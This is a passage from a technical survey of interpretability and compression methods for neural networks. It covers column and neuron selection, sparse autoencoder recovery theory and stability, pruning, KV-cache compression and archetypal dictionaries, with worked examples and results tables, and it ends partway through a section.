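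*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applies column selection to language models, but selects among atoms a sparse autoencoder has learned. For each batch of tokens, the method scores every atom, for instance by the length of its coefficient vector across the batch, and allows only a pool of the highest-scoring atoms in the codes. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, limiting the pool to three to five times K made it easier to detect given concepts from a few atoms, but made reconstruction modestly worse. On synthetic data with known features, the restricted autoencoders reconstructed much worse than the unrestricted one, and Oozeer and colleagues postponed testing how many true features they recover.

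### Letting the data represent themselves

Another approach starts with every token as a possible atom and discards most of them by optimisation. It sets A = AV, where V is an n-by-n matrix whose columns are the codes. In *See All by Looking at a Few*, Elhamifar, Sapiro and Vidal (2012) look for a V with few nonzero rows, since a token whose row is zero isn't used in any reconstruction. Minimising the number of nonzero rows is hard, so they minimise the sum of the rows' lengths instead, which is a convex problem.

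Row sparsity yields a small dictionary, but not sparse codes. Dyer and colleagues point out that penalties of this kind produce dense values within each surviving row, so most tokens use most of the chosen columns. The convex penalty may also keep a redundant column. In the three-column example, the row lengths sum to 2.83 with any two columns and 2.45 with all three, so the exact form of the problem keeps all three.

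*Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2012) also represents the data in terms of themselves, but makes each column of V sparse, so each point is represented by a few others, ideally from the same subspace. The method then uses these connections to cluster the points. Different points may rely on different neighbours, so the method need not produce a small dictionary. Both approaches also work with an n-by-n matrix, which would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for 8 billion tokens.

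Blum, Har-Peled and Raichel (2015), in *Sparse Approximation via Generating Point Sets*, obtain a small dictionary and sparse codes together by requiring each code's coefficients to be non-negative and add up to 1. Each approximation is then a weighted average of the chosen data points, so it lies in their convex hull. The main algorithm repeatedly adds the data point farthest from this hull and stops when all points are close enough to it. This resembles pivoted QR, with the hull in place of the span. Many points can lie outside the hull even after the chosen points span the whole space, so the algorithm can select more than d atoms.

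Sparse codes then take little extra work to find. To approximate a point in the hull, the method starts from the nearest atom. Each step finds the atom that lies farthest in the direction of the remaining error, then moves to the best point on the line between that atom and the current approximation. On the order of 1/ε² steps bring the error down to ε times the diameter of the data. Each step adds at most one atom, so the number of atoms needed doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or the size of the dictionary. By a related argument, 100 atoms suffice for an error of a tenth of the diameter. That is sparse for a dictionary of many thousands, but still a long list for a person to read.

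The guarantee for the dictionary itself is much looser. Suppose all points have length at most 1 and the hull of some k of them comes within ε of all the others. The algorithm then selects on the order of k/ε^(2/3) points, with error at most 8ε^(1/3) + ε. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, ε has to be about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the dictionary could be thousands of times larger than k.

### Pure columns and separability

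In the three-column example, (2, 1) lies outside the hull of the two pure columns because it is their sum. Their average, (1, 0.5), would lie on the line between them. When mixed columns are averages of pure ones, choosing columns can provably recover the true features.

Suppose every activation is a weighted average of r features w₁, …, w_r. The data are separable if, for every feature wⱼ, some token has exactly the activation wⱼ, called a pure column. In topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of topics, an anchor word plays the same role. It occurs in only one topic, so the words that appear alongside it reveal which words are common in that topic.

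The successive projection algorithm, which is pivoted QR stopped after r columns, finds the pure columns. Given the columns (2, 0), (0, 1) and their average (1, 0.5), it first picks (2, 0). The remaining residuals are (0, 1) and (0, 0.5), so it picks (0, 1) next and has both pure columns. If the sum (2, 1) replaces the average, the algorithm picks that mixture first.

The proof starts with the longest column, which must be pure because a weighted average of different vectors is always shorter than the longest of them. Removing its direction turns every activation into a weighted average of the features' residuals, with the same weights as before. The chosen feature's residual is zero, and the others are nonzero if the features are linearly independent. The longest residual therefore belongs to another pure column, and the argument repeats until all r features have been found.

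Activations add features together in varying amounts rather than averaging them. If all entries are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, dividing each column by the sum of its entries can correct for this. For example, the columns (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2/3, 1/3). The third is then a weighted average of the other two, and pivoted QR finds the two pure columns. The correction works whenever the features are non-negative and combine with non-negative coefficients, but it magnifies the noise in activations with small norms. In a residual stream, entries have both signs and their sum can be zero or negative, so one would first have to find a direction in which every feature has a positive component.

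*Beyond Vintage Rotation* (2026) identifies features from the number of pure examples instead of their extreme position. A data point is "simple" if only one of its coefficients is nonzero, and mixed if several are. If each feature has more simple points than there are points in a narrow cone around any mixed point, the representation is the only one with this property among all invertible linear changes of coordinates, up to rescaling and reordering the features. The data points don't have to be weighted averages of the features, and mixed points can be common as long as they don't cluster. However, each feature must still occur alone many times, which is a strong requirement for activations because they usually reflect several things at once.

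### More features than dimensions

Even with perfectly pure columns, successive projection stops after at most d features, as pivoted QR always does. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* has the same limit because it compares representations that differ by an invertible matrix. Under the superposition hypothesis, however, there are more features than dimensions.

Suppose a plane contains four features, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), each of which occurs alone. Successive projection finds two of them and stops. Blum and colleagues' algorithm could find all four because they are the corners of a square. But the codes would still be ambiguous, because the centre of the square is the average of the left and right corners and also of the top and bottom ones. If (0.4, 0.4) were a fifth feature, it would look like a mixture of the others. The shape of the convex hull is not enough to resolve such cases,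 so a theory of superposition needs additional assumptions, above all that only a few features are active at once.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a recovery theorem for learned dictionaries under such assumptions. They suppose that a model's representation of each text is a non-negative combination of at most K out of M true atoms, where M can be far larger than d. They also require, for some fixed γ > 0, that

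‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries, where D is the matrix of atoms. This lower restricted isometry property ensures that two different codes with K atoms never produce the same representation. For K = 2 it rules out a dictionary that contains (2, 0), (0, 1) and their sum.

Their first theorem concerns exact descriptions and assumes that every set of K atoms occurs together in enough different proportions. Under this assumption, no dictionary can describe all representations exactly with fewer than K atoms per text. Any dictionary with fewer than M atoms in total needs at least 2K of them for some text. A dictionary with M atoms that uses at most K per text must be the true one, apart from the order of its atoms.

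The second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold all the atoms, which is the realistic case. Its assumptions are stronger:

- The learned dictionary has the same K as the true one and satisfies the same condition on its atoms.
- Its expected squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest error possible for its size.
- Exactly K atoms are active on every text.
- When one atom is active, any other given atom has at least some fixed probability of being inactive.
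- The sizes of the active coefficients vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, with a probability density bounded above and below.

Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms except the m most common. A learned dictionary of m atoms then contains a close match for every true atom with

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m or M. Only the most common atoms are therefore certain to appear. If the i-th most common atom has a probability proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number grows like √m. For a dictionary of 131,072 atoms, that is a few hundred, multiplied by an unknown constant. In simulations, sparse autoencoders recovered a much larger share.

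The proof shows how a learned dictionary can find features that never occur alone. For each common combination of K atoms, the learned dictionary must contain K atoms of its own that span almost the same subspace, or its error would be too large. Intersecting these subspaces isolates single atoms. If "tree" occurs with "pavement" in some texts and with "car" in others, the planes for the two pairs intersect along the direction of "tree".

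When exactly K atoms are active on every text and K is at least 2, a chosen column never equals a true atom, because every column mixes several atoms. Columns in which one atom dominates are also extremely rare. If K is 32 and the coefficients are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that all but one of them are below 0.1 is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, so eight billion tokens would almost certainly not include an example. Real coefficients are probably less evenly spread, which would make such columns more common, but a dictionary of recorded activations would still depend on their occurring.

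The theorem does not show that training finds a suitable dictionary. It also allows any rule for computing sparse codes, while a sparse autoencoder must apply one linear map and then select the largest values. Whether the autoencoder's error comes within a constant factor of the optimum is an open question. Related features can also violate the fourth condition, as when every text about jazz is also about music. For such parent and child features, Peng and colleagues prove separately that the dictionary identifies when each feature is active, but that the directions are no longer unique.

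Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms on 90 million texts. About 70 per cent of the atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their atoms, while at most 15 per cent of PCA directions matched. The theory predicts this stability, but autoencoders with the same design could also learn similar atoms for other reasons, such as a shared bias in training. The experiments cover only vectors for whole texts, and Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a next step.

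## Features built from a few coordinates: sparse linear encoders and neuron selection, 2015 to 2026

Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis showed in 2015 that column subset selection can also produce good features with sparse loadings. Here it selects neurons (the rows of A) instead of tokens.

### Information loss

The information loss of a linear encoder H is the squared error that remains after the best possible linear decoder G has rebuilt the activations from their k features, Hᵀa:

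ℓ(H) = min over G of ‖A − GHᵀA‖².

PCA has the lowest possible loss, ‖A − A_k‖². An encoder is r-sparse if each feature depends on at most r neurons, and the problem is to find one with the smallest r for which

ℓ(H) ≤ (1 + ε)‖A − A_k‖².

Earlier methods for sparse PCA maximised explained variance instead, which in effect ties the decoder to the encoder. In the three-column example, the activations are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). If the only feature is the first neuron's value, the tied decoder returns that value and sets the second neuron to zero, for a squared error of 2. A free decoder also estimates the second neuron as a quarter of the first, which lowers the error to 1.5.

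The difference can be much larger. If 100 neurons always have identical values and a feature averages ten of them, a free decoder reconstructs all 100 exactly, while the tied decoder reconstructs only those ten and misses 90 per cent of the variance.

### From chosen neurons to an encoder

Suppose that some algorithm has already chosen r neurons, with r ≥ k, and that their values over all tokens form the rows of an r-by-n matrix R. Assume that these rows are linearly independent. The encoder then takes four steps:

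1. Write R = LP, where the rows of P have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and L is an invertible triangular matrix. This is a QR factorization of the transpose of R.
2. Compute B, the best rank-k approximation of the d-by-r matrix APᵀ.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition BL⁻¹ = YSZᵀ, where Z has r rows and k columns.
4. Copy the rows of Z into H at the positions of the chosen neurons, and fill the rest of H with zeros.

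The matrix BP is the best approximation of A that has rank at most k and uses only combinations of the chosen rows. Any such approximation has the form MP, and by Pythagoras

‖A − MP‖² = ‖APᵀ − M‖² + ‖A − APᵀP‖²,

so the best M of rank k is B.

The encoder loses no more than this approximation does. Its features are HᵀA = ZᵀR, and the decoder YS turns them into

YSZᵀR = BL⁻¹LP = BP.

The best decoder does at least as well, so any algorithm that selects rows whose span contains a good rank-k approximation yields a sparse encoder with the same error bound.

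All k features depend on the same r neurons and differ only in their weights. The features' values are usually dense, because a weighted sum of r neurons is zero only if the terms cancel or all the neurons are inactive. There also cannot be more features than neurons, so this method cannot produce an overcomplete dictionary.

### How many neurons the features need

To choose the neurons, Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis use the column-selection algorithm from *Near-Optimal Column-Based Matrix Reconstruction*. Its first 5k choices leave at most five times the squared error of A_k, and adaptive sampling adds the rest. For r > 5k, the expected information loss is at most

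(1 + 5k/(r − 5k)) ‖A − A_k‖².

Choosing 5k + 5k/ε neurons is therefore enough. For ten features (k = 10) and ε = 0.1, that is 550 neurons, which is more than a 512-neuron layer contains and about 13 per cent of a layer with 4,096 coordinates.

They also prove a lower bound by reversing the argument. If an encoder uses r neurons in total, every reconstruction from its features is a combination of those r rows of A. Its error is at least that of projecting A onto those rows, so the lower bound of 1 + k/r for column selection applies. For some matrices, any encoder whose error is within a factor of 1 + ε of PCA's must therefore use at least k/ε neurons.

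This lower bound applies to the number of neurons that all the features use together. The 2015 theorem states it for the number of neurons per feature, but the proof does not support that claim when k is greater than 1. The conference version, *Optimal Sparse Linear Encoders and Sparse PCA* (2016), states it correctly.

This distinction affects how easily the features can be interpreted. The matrix used to prove the limit consists here of k groups of similar neurons. One feature per group, each the average of 1/ε neurons from that group, gives an error within a factor of about 1 + ε of PCA's. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, each feature needs only ten neurons, whereas the general algorithm may build every feature from the same 5,500.

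### Building one feature at a time

An iterative version of the algorithm can use different neurons for different features. It finds one sparse feature, subtracts the best reconstruction from A, finds a sparse feature for the residual, and repeats. If the j-th feature uses 5 + 5j/ε neurons, rounded up, the expected loss after ℓ features is at most

(eℓ)^ε ‖A − A_ℓ‖² + εℓ^(1+ε) ‖A_ℓ − A₁‖².

The second term, which Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis describe as small, is small only if ε is much smaller than 1/ℓ. With ε = 0.01 and 100 features, the two factors are 1.06 and 1.05. The bound is then larger than ‖A − A₁‖², the error of PCA with a single feature.

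The iterative version does better in practice than its guarantee suggests. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis compared the iterative and batch versions with three methods that maximise explained variance, using two features each. They used PitProps, a 13-by-13 correlation matrix from 180 observations of timber props, and two 500-by-500 matrices of gene-expression data, Colon and Lymphoma. On all three, their encoders lost less information, while the competing methods explained more variance. The iterative version generally beat the batch version. In the 2016 paper, they report that lower information loss was associated with fewer classification errors in tests with six features and a sparsity of seven, though they call these experiments "not exhaustive".

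Lower loss did not clearly make the features easier to interpret. Limiting the number of variables in each feature does not prevent features from sharing variables or mixing positive and negative weights. On PitProps, a competing method produced one feature that adds variables 1 and 2 with equal weights and another that adds variables 3 and 4 with equal weights. Both features from the batch encoder use variables 2, 8 and 13, with weights of −0.8, −0.3 and 0.5 in one feature and −0.3, 0.3 and −0.4 in the other, which also gives variable 4 a weight of −0.8.

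### Naming both neurons and tokens

Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis also sketch a doubly sparse autoencoder, which restricts the decoder as well. It starts from the CUR approximation of Boutsidis and Woodruff, in which the linking matrix U has rank k and the numbers of rows and columns are both of order k/ε. Writing the singular value decomposition of U as FSGᵀ gives

CUR = (CFS)(GᵀR).

The features GᵀR depend only on the chosen neurons, and the k atoms (the columns of CFS) are combinations of the chosen tokens' activations. The squared error is still at most 1 + ε times that of A_k.

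In the three-column example, the CUR approximation built from the token (2, 1) and the first neuron has U = 0.45, which gives the atom (0.9, 0.45) and a squared error of 1.9. A free decoder would use the atom (1, 0.25) and reduce the error to 1.5, but that atom is not a multiple of any recorded activation.

This construction identifies the neurons a feature depends on and the texts its atom comes from. But each atom may mix all the chosen tokens, so no single text explains it, and the codes are still dense.

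### Removing neurons from a network

Neuron selection has a more direct use in compressing networks. In *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*, Chee, Damle and colleagues (2021) record a layer's activations A on unlabelled data and use pivoted QR to choose which neurons to keep. An interpolation matrix T then approximates A from the kept neurons' activations R, as A ≈ TᵀR. The pruned network replaces the next layer's weight matrix Mᵀ with MᵀTᵀ, which multiplies R instead of A, so it needs no extra layer.

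In the three-column example, pivoted QR keeps the first neuron, whose values have the larger sum of squares. The second neuron's values are roughly a quarter of the first's, so if the next layer gave the two neurons weights m₁ and m₂, the first neuron's new weight is m₁ + m₂/4.

Singular vectors don't work here because of the activation function. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so removing a neuron before the ReLU has the same effect as removing it afterward. A singular vector mixes the neurons' outputs, and in general no single neuron before the ReLU can produce that mixture.

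Chee and colleagues also bound the pruned network's error for a network with one hidden layer and one output. If E is the original mean squared error and D is the mean squared difference between the outputs before and after pruning, the pruned network's error is at most (√E + √D)². A more accurate interpolative decomposition reduces D on the pruning data, and with enough data D is also small on new examples from the same distribution.

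They then tested whether pruned versions of VGG-16, an image classifier, made the same decisions as the original on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Each pruned version needed half as many arithmetic operations.

| Network | Accuracy | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned by interpolative decomposition | 93.3% | 97.3% |
| Pruned by size of weights | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Full network trained independently | 93.6% | 93.0% |

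Accuracy alone would not show the difference. The network pruned by weight size agreed with the original hardly more often than an unrelated network did, which suggests that further training had largely replaced the original behaviour. The network pruned by the interpolative method was also trained further, but for 60 passes through the data instead of 200. Combined with another compression method, the interpolative method reached 95.9 per cent agreement without further training of the whole network.

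In another experiment, Chee and colleagues left one class out of the images used for pruning. Their pruned network used half the operations and lost a few percentage points of accuracy on the missing class. A network pruned by weight size lost nearly all its accuracy on that class, and further training without images of the class recovered none of it.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *MoDeGPT*, apply a similar method to the neurons of language models. They rank neurons by ridge leverage scores,

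sᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ(i)² · σⱼ²/(σⱼ² + λ),

where wⱼ(i) is the i-th entry of the j-th left singular vector and λ is a positive constant. An ordinary leverage score counts the top k directions fully and ignores the rest. The ridge version counts a direction almost fully if σⱼ² is much larger than λ, and hardly at all if it is much smaller.

Lin and colleagues keep the neurons with the highest scores and adjust the next weight matrix by least squares. They use other decompositions for the attention parts of each layer. With 25 to 30 per cent compression, models from the Llama and OPT families retained 90 to 95 per cent of their zero-shot performance. But like other rankings by leverage, this method can keep duplicate neurons that pivoted QR would reject.

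### Discrete empirical interpolation and CURing

CUR can also compress a model's weight matrices. In *CURing Large Models*, Park and Moon (2025) do this with the discrete empirical interpolation method (DEIM), which picks one position from each of the top singular vectors.

To choose columns, DEIM first picks the position of the largest entry of v₁ in absolute value. It then subtracts a multiple of v₁ from v₂ to make the entry at that position zero, and picks the position of the largest entry of the result in absolute value. Each later step approximates the next singular vector by a linear combination of the previous ones that matches it at every position chosen so far, then picks the position with the largest absolute error. DEIM chooses rows the same way from the left singular vectors.

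In the three-column example, v₁ is (0.653, 0.099, 0.751), so DEIM picks the mixture (2, 1) first. The remainder of v₂ is (−0.768, 0.768, 0), so the two pure columns tie for the second pick. Pivoted QR makes the same first choice and reaches the same tie.

For a weight matrix W with r chosen rows and columns, Park and Moon cite the bound

‖W − CUR‖ ≤ (η_p + η_q) σᵣ₊₁

in the spectral norm. The factors η_p and η_q are the reciprocals of the smallest singular values of the blocks that DEIM selects from the singular vectors. Each is below √(mr/3) · 2ʳ, where m is the number of rows or columns respectively. With r = 256 and m = 4,096, this limit is about 7 × 10⁷⁹. The actual factors are usually far smaller, and one can compute them after the selection.

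However, CURing chooses rows and columns of W by applying DEIM to the singular vectors of a different matrix, S, so the limit on η_p and η_q doesn't carry over. Each entry of S is the absolute value of a weight multiplied by the size of the corresponding input activation, a rule from a pruning method called WANDA. Taking absolute values can also hide differences between columns. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in W but become identical in S if their inputs have the same size.

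CURing compresses the layers that change their input least, measured by the angle between successive layers' outputs on 128 texts. In each of these layers, it replaces the weight matrices for the attention queries, the attention keys and the MLP gate with CUR approximations of rank 256. Compressing ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B took 129 seconds and had the effects shown below, where lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

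| Measure | Original | Ten layers compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.03 billion | 7.32 billion |
| Perplexity on C4, a collection of web text | 23.8 | 77.3 |
| Perplexity on WikiText2 | 566 | 705 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 82.1% | 75.8% |
| MMLU, questions from 57 subjects | 67.3% | 64.9% |

The compression is quick, but a 9 per cent reduction in size more than triples perplexity on C4. The original model's WikiText2 perplexity is extraordinarily high for a model of this quality, so WikiText2 is a poor test here.

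Park and Moon then train only the linking matrices U, so that the compressed model imitates the original on C4. This lowers the perplexity on C4 to 17.6, well below that of the original model. Training therefore did more than repair the damage from compression, and probably also adapted the model to short texts from C4.

The choice of rows and columns has little effect on how accurately CUR reproduces the weights. In layer 25, the norms of the three original matrices add up to 210.3, and the norms of the errors add up to 140.9 with CURing and 143.2 with random selection, so both approximations miss a large part of the weights. Random selection still gave the worst results on the language tasks. Small differences in weight error may affect performance on these tasks, or total error may be a poor measure of that effect.

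*Beyond Uniform SVD* (2025) keeps some columns of a weight matrix exactly and approximates the others with a truncated singular value decomposition, so only those others have to be close to low rank.

### Selecting cached tokens

While generating text, a language model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token in every attention layer. This cache grows with the length of the text, and one way to shrink it is to discard tokens. *Value-Guided KV Compression for LLMs via Approximated CUR Decomposition* (Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty, 2025) presents CurDKV, which uses leverage scores from CUR to select the tokens to keep.

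Their algorithm multiplies each token's key and value by a random matrix that reduces each to 20 numbers, then scores the token by the product of the two squared lengths. The projection preserves squared length on average, so the score is roughly the squared length of the key times that of the value, which is not really a leverage score. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring tokens and the first four. This is closer to length-squared sampling, except that it takes the top scores instead of drawing tokens at random, and it doesn't compute a linking matrix U.

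The theoretical argument for the method is also weak. Let V hold the values of all n tokens, and let V′ be the same matrix with the discarded values set to zero. Sengupta and colleagues bound the error in the attention output by

√n (‖V − V′‖ + 2‖V′‖).

By the triangle inequality, the bound is never less than √n‖V‖, its value when the cache keeps no tokens. It therefore gives no reason to keep any particular token.

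The experimental results are more favourable, but uneven. The experiments compare CurDKV with SnapKV, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, on 16 long-text tasks from the LongBench benchmark.

| Model and share of cache removed | CurDKV | SnapKV |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 30% | 48.9 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 90% | 35.7 | 33.7 |
| Mistral-7B, 30% | 45.6 | 42.1 |
| Mistral-7B, 90% | 29.1 | 32.6 |

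Sengupta and colleagues write that CurDKV is also slightly ahead on Mistral with 90 per cent removed, but it is behind in the table, whose figures match the averages of their scores for the individual tasks. More than half of CurDKV's lead on Llama with 30 per cent removed comes from one task, TREC, where it scores 67 and SnapKV scores 31. A simpler method that uses only the lengths of the keys scores 66 there.

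### Do the kept neurons keep their meaning?

Park and Moon argue that existing interpretations of a network remain usable after CURing because C and R consist of original columns and rows. Each column of the gate matrix contains the input weights of one neuron, and CURing keeps 256 of Llama-3.1-8B's 14,336 columns in each compressed layer.

A neuron can behave differently after compression even if its original weights are stored, because the product CUR with U = C⁺WR⁺ generally does not reproduce the chosen columns. In the three-column example, the chosen column (2, 1) becomes (1.8, 0.9). If its input is unchanged, the compressed layer first computes the original neurons' gate values, then mixes them through U and R to produce the values it uses. Training U changes this mixture again.

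Park and Moon give activation norms as evidence. For the queries in layer 25, the norm rises from 42.5 to 51.8 after compression and returns to 43.9 after training. But activations with the same norm can point in entirely different directions. Park and Moon also list differences that shrink with training, which they label weight errors. For layer 25 before training, these add up to 20.7, whereas the weight errors they report elsewhere for the same layer add up to 140.9. The differences presumably describe activations, but it is unclear exactly how.

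Even an exact match would show only that the compressed model resembles the original, not that its neurons have clear meanings. Park and Moon cite Bricken and colleagues, who found a neuron that responds to several unrelated kinds of text. A more relevant test would be to check whether features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model are active on the same tokens after compression.

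Superposition also limits what any selection of neurons can preserve. Suppose two neurons represent three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Keeping only the first neuron leaves the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which makes the last two features indistinguishable. Sparse loadings have the same problem. A feature that depends on one neuron has a short definition, but that neuron may help represent many things.

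Neurons can also be chosen by what they respond to, rather than by reconstruction error. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) compares each neuron's average activation on prompts for a target task with its average on distractor prompts, and removes the neurons that respond least selectively to the target task. Each remaining neuron has a measured connection to the task, though it may also respond to things in neither set of prompts.

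## Learned dictionaries and the attempt to tie them to data, 2023 to 2025

A dictionary whose atoms can point in any direction may be able to separate features that share the same neurons, which selecting neurons cannot do. Interpretability researchers had long used dictionary learning, and after 2023 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became a standard tool for it. Atoms learned this way are not tied to any particular activation, and by 2025 some researchers were trying to restore that tie.

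### Why sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues first tried to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with a hypothetical model that has a single on-off neuron and must predict which of four equally likely tokens, A, B, C or D, comes next. If the neuron is active only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and assigns equal probability to the other three, with an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Sharing the neuron lowers the loss, so training favours it.

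Dictionary learning leaves the model unchanged and looks for features in its recorded activations. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms before they settled on the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE can easily learn from billions of activations, which they believed were necessary for a large and varied body of text. They also worried that classical methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot access, because a network doesn't solve the NP-hard problem of finding the sparsest code. An SAE's encoder is built much like a layer of the model, so it should be about as good as the model at separating features.

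### Classical dictionary learning at scale

*DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) answered the first objection with a faster version of KSVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2006. KSVD alternates between computing a sparse code for every activation with matching pursuit and updating the atoms one at a time. To update an atom, it takes the activations that use that atom and subtracts the other atoms' contributions. The new atom is the leading left singular vector of the resulting matrix, which gives the matrix's best rank-1 approximation.

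DB-KSVD speeds up both steps of KSVD. It computes the inner products between atoms in advance, so matching pursuit can update its residuals without using the full vectors again. It also updates many atoms in parallel and processes activations in batches of 65,536. Learning 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B took about 8 minutes. Valentin and colleagues estimate that ordinary KSVD would have needed more than 30 days.

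DB-KSVD dictionaries were generally competitive with SAEs on six measures from SAEBench, a standard benchmark, except on how well a language model could describe what each atom responds to. The dictionaries also contained many nearly parallel atoms, which may explain the weaker descriptions. A variant that learns the atoms in groups, fitting each group to the residual from the previous groups, reduced this duplication and made the atoms easier to describe.

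In a post for the Stanford AI Lab about DB-KSVD, Valentin and colleagues quote both of Bricken and colleagues' reasons, but their results mainly address the first. Even on that point, Bricken and colleagues used about 3,000 times as many activations as they did. Valentin and colleagues saw no further improvement with more data at their dictionary sizes, but they cite a theoretical lower bound on the number of samples that grows with the square of the number of atoms. Under that bound, a dictionary of 131,072 atoms would need about 1,000 times as much data as one of 4,096. The similar scores of DB-KSVD and SAEs suggest that SAEs find good dictionaries despite their simple encoders, but they don't show whether a stronger encoder finds features that the model cannot use.

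Some SAEs combine the two approaches by using matching pursuit as the encoder. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), training adjusts the atoms through all the steps of the pursuit. An ordinary encoder computes all coefficients at once, so several similar atoms may respond to the same part of an activation. Matching pursuit removes that part before it picks another atom, which helps with hierarchies where related features point in similar directions. No step can increase the error, so users can add more atoms per activation after training. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that, on images of handwritten digits, such an SAE learned a more coherent dictionary than ordinary SAEs but chose less similar atoms for each image. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, lends some support to the worry about methods that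 are too strong. As the features overlapped more, the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed the data better but recovered the true features less well.

### Different seeds, different features

If SAEs found a model's true features, two training runs on the same data should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this with SAEs of 32,768 atoms, trained on activations from one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M over 8 billion tokens. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their initial weights.

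Paulo and Belrose took two SAEs trained with different seeds and paired their atoms one to one to maximize the average cosine between partners. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors, and counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the atoms were shared, though this is far more than chance would produce, since the best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.15. For SAEs with about 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30 per cent.

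In a comparison of nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the atoms in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These atoms were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features. Larger dictionaries and more active atoms per token reduced the overlap between SAEs, while longer training increased it. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, as in Bricken and colleagues' work, overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest coefficients for each token.

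In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 atoms and K = 64, on GPT-2 activations. On average, an atom had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. Most atoms reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Stable atoms accounted for most of the reconstruction and had more effect on the model's predictions. Unstable atoms activated less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. This fits Peng and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees recovery only for the most common atoms.

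The unstable atoms changed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned stayed much the same. Column selection has a similar ambiguity, because two different sets of tokens with the same span give the same projection CC⁺A. Part of what an SAE learns may thus be reproducible only as a subspace, with different directions in each run.

Agreement still depends strongly on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports stability of about 64 per cent for K = 64, 56 per cent for K = 128 and 16 per cent for K = 256, even after excluding atoms that were never active.

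### Archetypal sparse autoencoders

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make dictionaries more stable by building the atoms from data. They drew on archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. Every atom must be a weighted average of recorded activations:

D = AW,

where the entries in each column of W are non-negative and add up to 1. (Fel and colleagues store activations as rows and write D = WA, so their condition applies to the rows of W.) All atoms therefore lie in the convex hull of the activations. The encoder can be that of any ordinary SAE. Since its coefficients are non-negative, every reconstruction is a non-negative combination of recorded activations.

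W has one row for every activation, so it is far too large to train. Fel and colleagues worked on image models, where the activations belong to patches of an image instead of tokens. For DINOv2, an image model with 768 coordinates, they had 250 million patches, and a dictionary of 3,840 atoms would need almost a trillion weights. They therefore used K-means clustering to replace the activations with 32,000 centroids, the averages of the clusters. If P is the matrix of these centroids, the dictionary becomes D = PW, and W has about 123 million weights. P stays fixed during training. After each update, the method sets negative entries of W to zero and rescales each column to sum to 1.

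Using all the extreme points of the data would preserve the full hull, but finding them in hundreds of dimensions is infeasible. K-means worked better than the four alternatives that Fel and colleagues tried, which included several methods for finding outliers. But centroids lie inside the hull, so atoms built from them cannot reach its corners. The relaxed version makes up for this with a small correction:

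D = PW + Λ,

where no column of Λ may be longer than a preset limit δ. Training adjusts both W and Λ.

To measure stability, Fel and colleagues pair the atoms of two dictionaries D and D′ one to one and take the highest possible average cosine:

Stability(D, D′) = max over pairings π of (1/m) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i)),

where m is the number of atoms. A value of 1 means that the dictionaries contain the same directions. They also measure how far the atoms are from real data, as 1 minus the average cosine between each atom and its closest recorded activation. The table gives their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms. Convex NMF is an older method that also builds atoms from combinations of data points.

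| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on coefficients | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
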